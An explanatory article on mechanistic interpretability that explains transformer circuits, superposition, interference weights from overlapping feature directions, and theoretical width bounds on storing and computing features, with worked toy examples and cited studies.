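# Tracing information flow through neural networks when each unit carries several overlapping signals

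## What is being traced, and what does it mean for signals to overlap?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, with a few simple nonlinear steps in between. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, but nobody decides what the intermediate results should represent. Anyone who runs the network can print out all of these results, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what they mean. One of the field's main tasks is tracing computations, which means identifying the signals a network forms between input and output and finding the connections through which each signal affects the next.

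Tracing a signal would be fairly easy if each signal had its own part of the network. But often one neuron responds to several unrelated things, and one weight serves several purposes. Only some of this sharing is harmless, and telling which takes a little geometry.

### Inside a transformer

Most work on tracing now concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each token, assigns a probability to every possible next token. It keeps one running vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model stores for each entry in its vocabulary. A stack of blocks then adds to it. Each block has an attention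 layer followed by an MLP layer (short for "multilayer perceptron"). Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a block as two updates, which in simplified notation are:

x′ = x + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last block, a matrix turns the stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

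Each layer only adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and a late layer can use what an early one added. The stream carries information between layers without computing anything itself, and it is narrow compared with the layers it connects. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, while a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, there are 100 neurons below for every dimension of the stream, and another 100 above.

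Each neuron in an MLP layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through an activation function to get the neuron's activation. A common, simple activation function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream. So every neuron has a direction it reads from (the weights in its sum) and a direction it writes in (the vector it adds).

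MLP layers treat each token separately. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. A head has four matrices, Q, K, V and O, for query, key, value and output. For the token at position i, the head scores each token j up to and including i by the dot product (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ), and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The head then adds this to the stream of token i:

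Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ O V xⱼ

The formula separates the head's computation into two circuits. The QK circuit, made up of Q and K, determines which tokens the head attends to. The OV circuit, made up of V and O, determines what the head copies from those tokens and in what form.

Elhage and colleagues found a clear example of this division of labour in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. These models learn "induction heads", which continue sequences that have already occurred in the text. A head in the first layer copies some information about each token to the token after it. In the second layer, the QK circuit of an induction head compares the current token with this copied information, so the head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. The OV circuit then makes the model more likely to predict that token next. The researchers observed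 this on repeated names in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel and on repeated strings of random tokens, where knowledge of English is no help.

### Features, circuits and virtual weights

Neurons, attention heads and the single coordinates of an activation vector are units: they come with the architecture, and a researcher can read or change them directly. The signals worth naming need not line up with them. A feature is a signal that the network represents, such as "is written in French", an example from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, the essay that set the terms for much later work, took features to be directions in the space of a layer's activations. A direction may be a single neuron or a combination of many. If the features have values f₁, f₂ and so on, and directions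 w₁, w₂ and so on, the layer holds the vector

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

This is the linear representation hypothesis. It is an empirical claim with a good deal of support, and most tracing methods rest on it.

The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad because it includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat plus car. The second, "a property that humans understand", would exclude a real regularity in chemistry that a network detected but no chemist had noticed. They used the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

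A circuit is a set of connected features or units that together carry out an identifiable computation. The induction head and its helper in the layer below form one. In image classifiers, Olah and colleagues followed the weights by which detectors for wheels and windows feed a detector for cars. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study at Anthropic, gives an example from a language model. The researchers gave an 18-layer model the words "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which it completed with "basketball" at 65% confidence, and found two main routes to the answer. One ran from "plays" and "sport" to features that favour naming a sport, and raised the model's scores for both basketball and football. The other ran from Jordan's name to features about basketball, and raised the score for basketball while lowering the one for football. When the researchers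 suppressed the features at the start of either route, the answer changed a great deal and the other route changed much less, as expected if the two routes run in parallel.

The connections in a transformer take some work to find, because no single stored weight joins a feature in one layer to a feature several layers later. The two communicate through the stream. Elhage and colleagues introduced a way round this in their 2021 paper: multiply the matrix with which the later layer reads by the matrix with which the earlier layer writes. The entries of the product are virtual weights. For one pair of features,

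virtual weight = r · (M w)

Here w is the direction in which the earlier feature writes, r is the direction from which the later feature reads, and M is the product of the matrices on the path between them. If the signal stays in one token's stream, there are no matrices on the path, and the virtual weight is the dot product r · w. If the signal passes through an attention head, M is that head's product O V.

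In a stream with only two dimensions, suppose an earlier feature writes along (1, 0) and a later one reads along (0.6, 0.8). The virtual weight between them is 0.6, so when the earlier feature has the value 5, it contributes 3 to the later one. If a head also carries the signal to another token, and its O V turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), the virtual weight along that path is 0.8. The contribution there is 5 × 0.8 = 4, multiplied by the attention weight between the two tokens.

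The formula covers only linear steps. A path through another MLP layer has no fixed virtual weight, because the effect of that layer's activation functions depends on the input. Transformers also usually rescale the stream each time a layer reads from it, which multiplies every contribution by a factor that varies with the input.

### Polysemantic neurons and overlapping features

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, as one neuron in an image classifier does to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make tracing harder partly because the connections between their meanings multiply. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

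It is tempting to put polysemantic neurons down to a shortage of room. Two neurons are enough to show that they can arise without one. Let one feature lie along the first neuron, in the direction (1, 0), and another along the second, in the direction (0, 1). Each neuron then reports one feature. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The neurons' values become

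neuron 1 = 0.71 f₁ − 0.71 f₂

neuron 2 = 0.71 f₁ + 0.71 f₂

Both neurons are now polysemantic, but the two feature directions are still at right angles, so a readout along the first gives exactly f₁, whatever the value of f₂. No information is lost, and rotating back gives each neuron a single feature again. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, to argue that polysemanticity depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotation does not change the angles between feature directions.

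With a third feature, no rotation helps. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, and three that spread out evenly stand at 120 degrees to each other, where the dot product of any two is −½. A readout along the first direction now gives

f₁ − ½ f₂ − ½ f₃

The last two terms are interference, the part of the readout that comes from other features. How much harm it does depends on which other features are active. If only the first feature is active, with the value 1, the three readouts are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the recovery is exact. If the first two are both active with the value 1, each reads as ½. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the vector is zero, as it is when none is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

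Sharing of this sort is superposition. Elhage and colleagues used the word in 2022 for any representation of more features than there are dimensions. Shi and colleagues adopt a stricter definition from Prieto and colleagues, with two conditions on a set of features:

1. The direction of every feature in the set overlaps with that of at least one other, meaning that their dot product is not zero.
2. A single decoder recovers the value of every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance. The measure is R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for, where 1 is perfect recovery and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

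The rotated pair fails the first condition, no matter how mixed its neurons look. The second condition excludes directions so crowded that their values can't be recovered. Two overlapping features could satisfy both conditions in a layer with more dimensions than features, so the survey separately counts recoverable features per dimension. A count above one matters most for tracing, because then no choice of coordinates can remove the overlap.

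The second condition doesn't specify the kind of decoder, and the choice can determine whether the condition is met. Suppose a single number h = f₁ − f₂ stores two independent features, each of which equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A ReLU decoder reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second, and is wrong only when both are active. Its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.99 when each feature is active 1% of the time. The best linear readout has an R² of 0.5 however rare the features are, so a linear test may miss a signal that is present.

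That example also suggests why a network would represent features in overlapping directions despite the interference. Features that are rarely active seldom interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. These were tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and the researchers said they did not know how much would carry over to real ones. Real features also tend to occur together, and then interference can help. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress records of which words appear in passages of Wikipedia text, and found that the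 directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped so that the presence of one helped to reconstruct the other.

Researchers usually try to recover features from superposition by training a second network to estimate them. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a much larger set. A transcoder learns to approximate an MLP layer's output from its input, using a wide layer in which only a few neurons are active at a time. Both tools produce learned features, which may or may not match the features the network uses.

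### One prompt or every prompt

The two routes to "basketball" explain one answer to one prompt. The trace gives each active feature's contribution to later features on that prompt. This contribution is the feature's activation multiplied by its virtual weights, with the prompt's attention weights included. A global circuit is more ambitious because it describes a computation that holds across all inputs.

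A trace of one prompt can be correct and still be a poor guide to the global circuit. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine an experiment on a single input in which a feature for Polish surnames is important for activating a later feature. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would have worked as well, or whether there are texts where the Polish feature is active and the later one is inactive. Averaging over many inputs gives a broader picture but obscures what mattered on any one of them.

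Virtual weights seem a natural way to close this gap, because the dot product between a write direction and a read direction is the same for every input, and only the activation that multiplies it changes. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the goal of reading a network like a computer program, and the obvious way to do that is to read its weights. But overlapping features create interference weights, which are virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to what the network does. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives avoiding them as the main reason for tracing single prompts. On a single prompt most features are inactive, and an inactive feature contributes nothing, however large its virtual weights are. Someone who reads the weights directly, without a prompt, sees all the interference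 weights at once.

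## Why do overlapping signals create connections the network does not use?

Interference weights are easiest to see in a network with a job so simple that anyone can list the connections it needs. The toy network that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 has such a job. It receives a list of feature values x, compresses the list into a shorter vector h, and tries to restore it as x′:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

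The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions w₁, w₂ and so on, so h is the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, takes the dot product of h with each of these directions. The bias b is a list of constants, one per output, that training adjusts together with W.

Elhage's team used the network to study how features share a layer. In their 2025 note on interference weights, Olah and colleagues kept the equations but read them as a circuit meant to copy each input feature to its matching output. Each output should depend on its matching input with a weight of 1 and on every other input with a weight of 0. The intended weights therefore form an identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

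No stored weight runs straight from an input to an output, though. Every signal passes through h, and substituting the first equation into the second gives the effective connections:

x′ = ReLU(Ux + b), with U = WᵀW

The entry Uᵢⱼ is the virtual weight from input j to output i, and it equals the dot product wᵢ · wⱼ. Each pair of overlapping features therefore has a virtual weight that the copying task doesn't require, called an interference weight. More generally, when the features of two layers are in superposition, so are the weights between them. Olah and colleagues call this weight superposition.

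### Five features in a plane

Take the pentagon, the arrangement that training found for five rarely active features in two dimensions. Number the features in order round it and give each direction a length of 1. Neighbours are then 72 degrees apart, with a dot product of 0.309. Features that aren't neighbours are 144 degrees apart, with a dot product of −0.809. The full set of virtual weights is:

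| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Output 2 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 |
| Output 3 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| Output 4 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 |
| Output 5 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 |

Five of the 25 weights do the copying, and the other twenty are interference. The squares of those twenty add up to 7.5, which Shi and colleagues show is the lowest total possible for five directions of length 1 in a plane, so rearranging the directions would not eliminate the interference.

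Now set every bias to −0.309, which exactly cancels what one active neighbour adds to an output. With each active input at 1, the outputs are:

| Active inputs | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network reconstructs a feature that is active alone correctly, apart from some shrinkage. It reconstructs two active neighbours exactly, because each offsets the bias on the other's output. Features 1 and 3 are not neighbours, and they cancel each other when both are active. Output 1 receives 1 − 0.809 − 0.309, which is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero, and the same happens to output 3. Output 2 receives 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309 even though feature 2 is absent, because feature 2's direction lies between those of features 1 and 3.

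Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks compensate for the shrinkage with longer feature directions. In the pentagon, a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.447 would give a lone feature a reading of 1, but would also increase the false reading of feature 2 to 0.447. Such errors add little to the network's loss because they are rare. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, exactly one is active on about 20% of inputs, while two that aren't neighbors in the pentagon, such as 1 and 3, are active together on about 1%.

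Suppose that feature 1 is "is written in French", feature 2 is "is a legal contract" and feature 3 is "is about cooking". Someone tracing the network on a French recipe would find the contract output active at 0.309, with equal contributions of 0.309 from French and cooking. Either contribution alone would only cancel the bias, so this looks like a small logic gate that detects contracts from the combination of French and cooking. An experiment would appear to confirm it, since setting either input to zero switches the contract output off. The weights of −0.809 between French and cooking would look like a learned rule that French texts are not about cooking. The arithmetic and the experiment are both correct, but the tracer would be wrong to assume that the network has these connections because they are useful.

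An attacker could use these connections to fool the network. For example, raising the two inputs on either side of the contract input could switch on the contract output without changing the contract input itself. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small hostile changes of this kind as superposition formed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that changing the amount of superposition in toy models changed their robustness, and that changing their robustness changed the amount of superposition. The researchers could not test whether superposition affects robustness in ResNet18, an image classifier, because they could not vary superposition directly.

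For this reason, Olah and colleagues want to separate interference weights from real ones without forgetting about the interference weights. They think alignment research can probably concentrate on the real weights, but they aren't fully convinced, and they suspect that the prospects for global circuit analysis may depend on whether it can.

### What counts as interference?

In a copying circuit, the intended weights are obvious. Nobody knows the intended weights of a language model, so a definition of interference can't depend on knowing them. Olah and colleagues consider two such definitions.

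The ideal weights are those the network would learn if every pair of features had its own weight, trained directly and without the narrow layer. The interference between two features is their observed virtual weight minus their ideal weight. In the pentagon, training without the narrow layer could reach the identity matrix with no bias, so all twenty off-diagonal weights are entirely interference.

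In other cases, the comparison with the retrained weights is less exact. Learned features are rarely pure, so the retrained weights may keep a little interference that happens to help, unless a small penalty discourages it. They may also gain connections that the original network had no room for, in which case they describe a better network than the one being studied. Retraining several matrices at once can also change the features and create new superposition in the extra space.

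The other definition is based on the loss, the average error that training minimises. A virtual weight is real if removing it alone raises the loss, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* adopts this definition, which classifies each weight as a whole, whereas the ideal-weight definition can divide a weight into a real part and an interfering part.

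The pentagon shows how the two definitions can disagree. The weight of 0.309 from input 2 to output 1 is interference by the ideal-weight definition. When features 1 and 2 are both active, this weight brings output 1 up to exactly 1, and without it the output would be 0.69. When features 2 and 5 are both active, the weight helps raise output 1 to 0.309, and without it the output would correctly be zero. These effects on the squared error are equal and opposite, so removing the weight does not change the loss if no more than two features are ever active and all pairs are equally common. If features 1 and 2 tend to occur together, removing the weight increases the loss, so the weight is real by the loss definition.

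In Prieto and colleagues' network, the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" is interference that helps. They add that such interference lines up imperfectly with the signal on new data with different correlations. If we judge whether a weight is real by its effect on the loss, the same weight can therefore be real on one body of text and interference on another.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that removing weights one at a time also ignores how they act together. On the French recipe, removing either of the two weights into the contract output eliminates the whole false reading. A one-at-a-time test therefore attributes the full error to each weight, and their effects add up to twice the error they cause together.

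### Comparing a language model with toy networks

The idea of interference weights grew largely out of a puzzle in a small language model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract 4,096 learned features from the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer. They then computed each learned feature's "logit weights", the virtual weights from that feature to the score of every token in the vocabulary. One learned feature responds to Arabic script. Most of its logit weights cluster around zero, and a small, separate group of high weights belongs mainly to tokens used in writing Arabic.

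The researchers also trained a second transformer that differed only in its random seed, which sets the starting weights, and found a matching Arabic feature in it. The activations of the two features had a correlation of 0.91 over about 41 million tokens, so they responded to nearly the same text, but their logit weights had a correlation of only 0.23. Both features gave high weights to the Arabic tokens. They disagreed on the large group of weights in the middle of the distribution, which Bricken and colleagues took to be interference.

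A learned feature for an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS One was more extreme. Its activations correlated at 0.98 with those of its counterpart in the other model, but the two features' logit weights were negatively correlated. The only token with a high weight in both was the full stop that follows the abbreviation. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature's effect on other tokens may not matter if the rest of the model has already made those tokens implausible. Weights that don't matter for this reason count as interference under the loss definition.

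Olah and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a toy network where they knew which weights the task needed. They compressed 100 features, each active 2% of the time, into 20 dimensions. That gives 10,000 virtual weights, of which the copying task needs 100. They stopped training early, because this matched the language model better, and classified the weights by their effect on the loss. The histogram of all the weights resembled the ones from the language model. When they trained a second network with a different seed, the real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With full training, the real weights matched perfectly across the two networks. The interference weights became more regular but still differed.

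Five features can be placed around the pentagon in twelve different ways, all of which copy equally well and give U the same diagonal. In some of these arrangements French and cooking are neighbours, and the virtual weight between them is 0.309. Otherwise it is −0.809. This suggests that the task determines the real weights but leaves much of the rest to chance.

Disagreement between seeds is not a reliable test for interference. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, correlations between features strongly influenced which ones shared dimensions, so two networks trained on the same data may end up with some of the same interference. Olah and colleagues trained a network on two groups of 100 features, where features from different groups were never active together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. A large virtual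 weight can therefore connect two features that are never active together, in which case the network does not use the connection.

If interference weights were always small, a tracer could ignore everything below some cutoff. That works for the Arabic feature but fails for another learned feature in the same language model, which responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Its high logit weights shade gradually into the heap around zero. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues replaced the copying task with a more complicated circuit:

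y = ReLU(Ax + v)

A is a matrix of intended weights among 128 features. The features fall into eight blocks of 16. Only weights within a block can be nonzero, and about one in ten of those is. That gives roughly 200 nonzero weights out of 16,384, with values between 0 and 1. The constant v is −0.1 for every output. The researchers trained a network to imitate this circuit through a layer of 16 dimensions, with inputs active 30% of the time and separate matrices for compressing and restoring. In the trained network, real weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so any cutoff would remove some connections the circuit needs and keep some it doesn't.

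The resemblance to the language model is suggestive but not proof. Olah and colleagues presented their results as preliminary. They searched for a setting that would show the overlap, but found none that kept all the properties they wanted when training ran to completion. Bricken and colleagues had also explained the base64 feature differently. Its tokens also occur in ordinary text. For example, "fr" is both a piece of base64 and an abbreviation for French, so it makes sense for a model to raise its score only moderately. The toy networks show that interference is enough to produce the pattern, but a middling weight of this sort may be real rather than interference. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has since supplied more direct evidence by measuring how individual weights affect the loss of a trained transformer.

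### Why perfect features would not help

Better feature estimates would not eliminate the spurious connections. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders only estimate features, but interference also occurs in the toy networks, where the features are the inputs themselves and researchers know them exactly. Knowing the five directions in the pentagon gives the exact table of 25 weights, but it is not enough to tell which five matter. In a copying circuit, the weights that matter lie on the diagonal. Between two layers of a language model, the later features generally differ from the earlier ones, so there is no diagonal to look for.

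The interference comes from the narrow layer. The pentagon network stores only ten numbers, two for each direction, and all 25 virtual weights follow from them, so training can't change one virtual weight without changing others. To remove the weight of −0.809 between features 1 and 3, training could turn direction 3 until it is perpendicular to direction 1. But direction 3 would then be only 18 degrees from direction 2, and their virtual weight would rise from 0.309 to 0.951. The same constraint applies to features in a transformer's narrow residual stream.

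Someone who knows the directions might still hope to calculate the ideal weights from the stored ones. That requires a rule for how the narrow layer combines them. Olah's first account of weight superposition, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), assumed that they add up:

M ≈ Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ vᵢuⱼᵀ

In this formula, M is the stored matrix, aᵢⱼ is the ideal weight from feature j in the earlier layer to feature i in the later one, and uⱼ and vᵢ are the directions of features j and i. Each term is a matrix that reads along uⱼ and writes along vᵢ. Two ideal weights interfere in proportion to the product of their sources' overlap and their targets' overlap. Suppose the only ideal connection runs from feature a to feature b, with weight 1. If source c overlaps with a by 0.3, and target d overlaps with b by 0.3, the stored matrix also connects c to b with a weight of 0.3 and c to d with a weight of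 0.09.

If the additive rule held, recovering the ideal weights would resemble a problem in compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing long lists of mostly zeros from a smaller number of sums. But by 2025 Olah and colleagues had come to believe that weights often don't add up this way. In their example, a network has to double each of two features that share one dimension, as in h = f₁ − f₂. Multiplying h by 2 gives 2f₁ − 2f₂, so one stored weight of 2 doubles both features. The additive rule adds a 2 for each feature and predicts a stored weight of 4, which would make every result twice as large as it should be. In this case the stored weight is closer to the maximum of the ideal weights than to their sum.

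With only two features pointing in opposite directions, one could treat the weight they share as a single part of the network with one function, doubling. This is harder to justify when features overlap at other angles, because they share only some of the weight and need different values for the rest. Olah and colleagues give their 128-feature network as an example.

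## Why does tracing get harder as more signals share the same space?

In the pentagon, each feature has only four accidental connections. A layer of a language model may represent 100,000 features or more, and the number of accidental connections then depends on three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- n, the number of features that the layer represents
- m, the number of dimensions it has
- k, the number of features that are active at once

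The simplest measure of the degree of superposition is n/m, the number of features per dimension, which counts directions whether or not a decoder can read them. Shi and colleagues use a stricter measure, the number of recoverable features per dimension. They take the largest set of overlapping features that one decoder of a given type can recover to within a stated tolerance, and divide its size by m. For the earlier example of two rare features stored as h = f₁ − f₂, the result is 2 with a ReLU decoder but 0 with a linear one, at any tolerance stricter than one half.

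We can also measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. For directions of length 1, a feature's share is 1 divided by the sum of its squared dot products with every direction in the layer, including its own. Each feature in the pentagon has a share of 2/5. The shares in a layer never add up to more than m, the number of dimensions.

### What happens with random directions

Nobody knows the directions of all the features in a language model, so calculations have to assume them, most easily as random vectors of length 1. Two such vectors in a space with m dimensions are nearly perpendicular when m is large. Their dot product is zero on average and has a typical size of 1/√m, which is about 0.03 when m is 1,000.

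Suppose that k features are active, each with the value 1. A readout of one of them gives 1 plus its overlaps with all the others. Since the overlaps have random signs, they partly cancel, and their sum has a typical size of

√(k/m)

With m = 1,000 and k = 100, this noise is 0.32. The number of features n does not appear in the formula, because an inactive feature adds nothing to the readout.

A network can filter out some of this noise with a threshold, which works very well up to a certain number of active features and then fails quickly. Suppose there are 100,000 features, each with a detector neuron that switches on when the readout exceeds 0.5. With 10 features active, the noise is 0.1, and almost no detectors switch on by mistake. With 25 active, about 80 switch on by mistake. With 100 active, about 5,700 do, far more than the 100 features that are present.

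Reading the weights directly raises a different problem, which depends heavily on n. Suppose two layers with 100,000 features each are joined by a stream of 1,000 dimensions, and the write and read directions are random. A virtual weight of magnitude 0.1 is then a little over three times the typical size, and about one pair of features in 640 exceeds it by chance. Each feature in the first layer therefore has about 160 accidental connections stronger than 0.1. Over three such steps, about four million accidental paths lead from a single feature, or about 40 to each feature in the last layer.

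| Features n | Dimensions m | Accidental connections above 0.1, per feature | Three-step paths from one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 160 | 4 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 4 billion |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 1.5 | 4 |

Ten times as many features give each feature ten times as many accidental connections, while doubling the width removes nearly all of them. This is because the number of features only multiplies the count, but the width, m, appears in an exponent. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a standard bound, by which at most a share 2·exp(−mμ²/2) of random pairs of directions overlap by more than μ. By the paper's formula, about 5,500 dimensions are enough to make it 99% likely that no two of 100,000 directions overlap by more than 0.1, and about 6,400 are enough for a million directions.

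The first and last rows of the table have the same number of features per dimension, so n/m alone doesn't measure how hard a network is to trace. The ratio gives each feature's total squared overlap with the others, which is about 100 in both rows. In the wider layer, this total is spread over more, weaker connections, which a cutoff removes more easily.

On a single prompt, most of these accidental connections lead to inactive features. If 0.1% of the features are active, one feature's 160 accidental connections reach 0.16 active targets on average. Starting from all 100 active features, a tracer would expect about 0.4 accidental three-step paths in total, compared with four million per feature when reading the weights. Tracing single prompts, as attribution graphs do, therefore avoids nearly all of these paths. It helps less with weak connections, because the noise of 0.32 comes mostly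 from overlaps well below 0.1 and is present on every prompt with 100 active features.

### Could a better arrangement avoid the noise?

Training might arrange the directions better than chance does. Lloyd Welch showed in 1974 how little there is to gain. Among n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

or more. For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions this is 0.0315, almost exactly the typical overlap of random directions. The total tells the same story. By the bound that Shi and colleagues give, the squared overlaps must add up to at least n(n − m)/m, and random directions exceed this minimum by only about 1%.

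So training can hardly reduce the total overlap, but it can redistribute it. If every pair overlapped equally, no connection would be stronger than about 0.03, so all the accidental connections above 0.1 would disappear. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that this arrangement is possible for at most m(m + 1)/2 directions, or about 500,000 when m is 1,000. The noise in each readout would still be about √(k/m). Training could instead concentrate the overlap on pairs of features that are never active together.

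Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be for readouts to work on every combination of up to k active features, out of n possible features. They distinguish between representing features linearly, as a sum of directions, and reading them linearly, with one dot product for each feature. If the readouts must be linear, a width of order k² log n is enough, and a width of order (k²/log k) · log(n/k) is necessary. Compressed sensing instead searches for the smallest set of feature values that would produce the observed activations, and needs a width of order k log(n/k). Doubling the number of active features therefore requires about four times the width for linear readouts and about twice the width for the search. Adding more possible features requires little extra width in both cases, because n appears only in a logarithm.

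The sufficient width follows from choosing directions whose overlaps are all below ε/k, where ε is the permitted error. Even if k active features all interfere in the same direction, they add less than ε. The proof that a linear readout can't do much better has several steps:

1. Put the dot products of all read directions with all write directions in a table. With only m dimensions, this table has a rank of at most m, which limits how many of its rows can be independent.
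2. A table with entries near one on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If m is too small, every large enough group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
3. If every such group contains an interfering pair, there must be many of these pairs, and some feature must be in at least 2k of them as the one whose readout suffers.
4. At least k of those 2k overlaps have the same sign. Activating those k features together produces an error larger than ε.

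That last step also explains why the theorem gives a much more pessimistic bound than the calculation with random directions, where the width needed for a given noise level grows in proportion to k. The theorem covers the worst combination of features, in which the overlaps can all have the same sign. With m = 1,000, 99 such overlaps of typical size add up to about 3, ten times the ordinary noise. A method that traces typical prompts accurately may therefore fail on prompts an attacker chooses.

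Garg and colleagues showed that, for features that are either present or absent, adding a bias and an activation function to each readout doesn't help much. A neuron reads the stream this way, so a single layer can't match a compressed-sensing search. Elhage and colleagues had made a similar observation about their toy networks and treated the limits of compressed sensing as an upper bound on how much superposition those networks could have.

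The number of features that linear readouts can recover also depends on how error is measured. Garg and colleagues limit the absolute error, and by that standard linear readouts can recover exponentially many features, but they do far worse when measured by R². If the features are uncorrelated, a bound in the survey by Shi and colleagues implies that the R² scores of any set of linear readouts add up to at most m, the number of dimensions, so the average score is at most 1% when there are 100 features per dimension. The two results are compatible because an error that is small in absolute terms can still be large relative to a feature's variance. A feature that is active on 0.1% of inputs has a variance of only 0.001, and a steady error of 0.1 is ten times that when squared.

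### Computing takes more room than storing

A network must also compute new features from the ones it stores, which takes much more width than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves this for several families of tasks in which each feature is either present or absent. These tasks include outputting the input features in a new order and computing a given list of ANDs, each true when two particular features are both active.

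They argue by counting the ways to order the features. For 100,000 features, there are so many that specifying one order takes about 1.5 million bits. The weights must contain this information, since they determine which order the network produces. A layer with 1,000 × 1,000 weights could hold it only if each weight stored at least 1.5 bits. In general, computing n output features needs a width of order √(n log n), whereas storing them needs a width of order log n. A network of width m can therefore compute at most about m²/log m features, which is roughly 100,000 for m = 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

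The bound assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight. It applies to an architecture that can carry out any task in the family, given the right weights, so it doesn't limit a network built for one specialised task. Adler and Shavit also designed networks that come close to the bound when at most two inputs are active at a time. These networks send each input to shared groups of neurons that serve as channels for particular outputs.

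*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that compute the AND of every pair of features without using a separate neuron for each pair. Each neuron reads a small random subset of the features, adds up their values, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only when at least two of its features are present. A neuron that reads "French", "recipe" and "question" responds to any two of them, so its output is the same for a French recipe and a recipe in the form of a question. To read the AND of "French" and "recipe", one averages all the neurons that read both. A French recipe activates all of these neurons, while a recipe in the form of a question activates only the few that also read "question".

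These networks always compute all pairs, so their weights don't need to specify which task to perform, and the networks can be narrower than Adler and Shavit's bound would suggest. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the necessary width grows roughly as the square root of the number of input features. These results are about very large networks. For separate inputs, the sufficient width includes the eighth power of log n, and Shi and colleagues calculate that this power is about 25 billion for a million features.

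If a language model worked like this, no single neuron on a path would correspond to a step of the computation, and some steps would have no meaning of their own because they would only remove noise. Hänni and colleagues added layers that do this to the features because small errors grow from layer to layer. They cite weak evidence for something similar in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Small changes to its activations hardly affect its output, as one would expect if later layers corrected the changes.

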